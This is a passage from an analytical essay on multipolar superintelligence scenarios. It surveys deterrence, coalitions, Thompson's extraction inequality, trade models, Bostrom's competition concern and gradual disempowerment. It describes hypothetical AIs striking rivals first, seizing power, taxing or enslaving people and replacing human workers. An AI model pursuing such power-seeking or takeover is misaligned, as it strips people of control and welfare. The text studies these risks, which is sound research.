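Deterrence is the most familiar reason for several powers to survive. The attack-and-defence model that produced a 92% chance of a single winner had only two AIs, and the first knew it was ahead. The philosophers who built it found that attacking becomes much less attractive when there are many AIs and none is sure of its position. An AI preparing an attack risks being struck first by one that is further ahead. It also has to beat every rival, and an AI with an 80% chance against each of five rivals has only about a 33% chance of beating them all, if the results are independent.

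Weaker powers can also form a coalition against a strong one, as European states did against Napoleon. A power with 40% of the world's military strength might defeat any single rival but lose to the other 60% acting together. The rivals would have to notice the danger and trust one another long enough to act, and a very fast intelligence explosion might not leave them enough time.

Countries that need one another's chips, minerals or food have less to gain from war. Advanced robots could weaken this restraint, because a country that could make everything at home would lose less by breaking with its suppliers. Distance should be a more lasting obstacle to control by a single power. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply from a colony there. It couldn't supervise the colony closely, although it might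 have sent AIs that shared its values.

Distrust between the powers discourages mergers and treaties, which keeps them separate, but it also makes a first strike more tempting. Defences that can stop a dangerous AI from taking over also stop a well-meaning AI from disarming the dangerous one.

A world of many advanced AIs could last a long time if several developers stay close in capability and defence is fairly strong. However, any constant risk that one power would come to dominate would add up over time. A stable balance of power can also involve a lot of fighting, as it did in Europe for centuries.

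### Whether plurality would protect people

The philosophers behind the attack-and-defence model think people would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single ruling AI would probably not share them, but about ten in a hundred AIs might, and those could bargain on people's behalf. With many AIs, people would also get another chance if the first system turned out badly.

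This depends on the AIs being reasonably independent. If all hundred were trained similarly, there might be a 10% chance that all of them shared human values and a 90% chance that none did, which is the same gamble as before. Ten friendly AIs might also be little help in a war among the other ninety. The philosophers acknowledge that people could be casualties of long conflicts between AIs, so they only tentatively prefer many AIs to one.

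In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson makes a case for plurality that doesn't depend on any AI being friendly. He assumes that the superintelligences care nothing for people and are too strong for any government to punish. A local AI wants the zinc that people produce and can take all or only some of it. If it takes everything, people leave for the territory of a rival that takes less.

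In his model, *S* is what the AI gets in a year when it takes everything, *T* is what it gets each year if it takes only some, and *s* is what it gets each year after people have left. The discount factor *d* measures patience. At 0.9, the AI values a tonne of zinc next year as much as 0.9 tonnes now. Taking only some is better for the AI if

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI holds back when *d* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. If leaving is so difficult that *s* is 25, *d* has to be at least 0.93. If *s* is 30 or more, the AI loses nothing when people leave, so it won't hold back however patient it is.

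Thompson applies the same inequality to a single AI with no rivals and finds that it could still have reason to hold back. People can't leave, but they have little reason to produce zinc if the AI takes it all, so *s* is still low. A patient AI would therefore tax them and leave them enough to keep working. Even an AI with only one chance to take things might pay in advance, because it can't steal zinc that people haven't produced yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI too impatient to care about future production. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers suggest for safety, could backfire.

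### What people would have to offer

The first weak point in Thompson's argument is the assumption that people can leave. An AI strong enough to take whatever it wants could presumably also close its border, as human rulers have often done. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after around three million people had left. Rival AIs might also agree not to accept one another's refugees, and Thompson accepts that such collusion would leave people with a monopolist. Even with open borders, people need a rival that treats them better, and his model assumes that one exists.

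A more serious difficulty is that the AI has to want something people produce. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The AI might prefer to spend its time on spacecraft and leave the zinc to people. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people earn enough to live on, or that they keep their land. Suppose the land and energy that support one worker would yield $50 a day if machines used them, while the worker produces $10 worth of zinc in the same time. An acquisitive AI would gain by replacing the worker. A patient AI would be more likely to do this, because replacing people is an investment that pays off later.

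Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it isn't clear what they would pay with if the AI already had everything it needed. He allows that an AI might enslave people and treat them well enough to keep them productive, which would be terrible even though it avoids what he considers the worst outcome.

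Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, question whether the weaker side would want to trade at all. Their simplest model has two agents and a fixed amount of money. If each spends everything on the other's products, each ends up with half the money on average. If one buys only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, the first eventually holds all the money. Buying from the other agent is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar spent on its products brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on one's own. People and weaker AIs buy nothing from far stronger AIs in some versions with more agents, so the stronger AIs contribute nothing to them.

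This is a useful warning that a powerful AI isn't automatically valuable to everyone, but the result depends on prices staying fixed. The model measures benefit per dollar, so an AI that halved its price would double the benefit and could win the customer back. Cai and colleagues also assume that spending habits don't change as the money moves, but real economies adjust, and poor countries do buy from rich ones.

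### Competition without a villain

Bostrom fears that under unchecked competition, rival AIs could not be kind without falling behind, just as hobbyists in his example lose out to those who devote everything to growth. In *Superintelligence* he imagines a highly advanced technological society in which nobody is conscious, and calls it a "Disneyland without children".

The danger depends on how fast less efficient groups fall behind, and on whether they lose what they already have. If two groups start at the same size, and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 9% because it supports people, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after one century and almost 100 times as large after five centuries. If the rates were 100% and 90%, the first would be about 170 times as large after one century. In both cases the 9% or 90% group's share of the world would shrink, but the group would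 keep growing, and it would be in danger only if the larger group could take its territory. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger if attack is easier than defence, or if AIs compete for a fixed supply of land and energy that nobody securely owns.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence even if no AI seizes power or disobeys its owner. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, could worry less about what its citizens thought. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to keep in others, since people with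 less income have less political influence.

Competition between many powers could speed the process up. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower than one that didn't, and a country that limited automation might fall behind its neighbours. Drexler doubts that this pressure would extend to the most important decisions. He agrees that machines' speed can give them an advantage in battles and trading, but he thinks strategy depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed, so leaders can ask AI for options and still choose for themselves. That may be true at first. But a leader who has followed the AI's advice 99 times out of 100, and regretted the one exception, may start to approve whatever it recommends.

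The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on the assumption that people lose influence when they stop being useful. Many countries that live on oil revenue are authoritarian, which gives this some support. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, and retired people in many countries have a lot of political influence although they no longer work. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it had oil, which suggests that it matters whether such institutions are in place first. Pensioners are a less reassuring example, because the people who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves, and an AI system would have no similar reason to support people.

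Laws could replace some of the influence people now get from being needed. They could secure the vote, a share of the income from AI, and ownership of land and energy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping AI agents in controlled markets with audits, reputation systems, and human approval for actions that affect the outside world. These protections would have to hold in several competing countries, and officials would have to enforce them even when an AI could do the officials' jobs.
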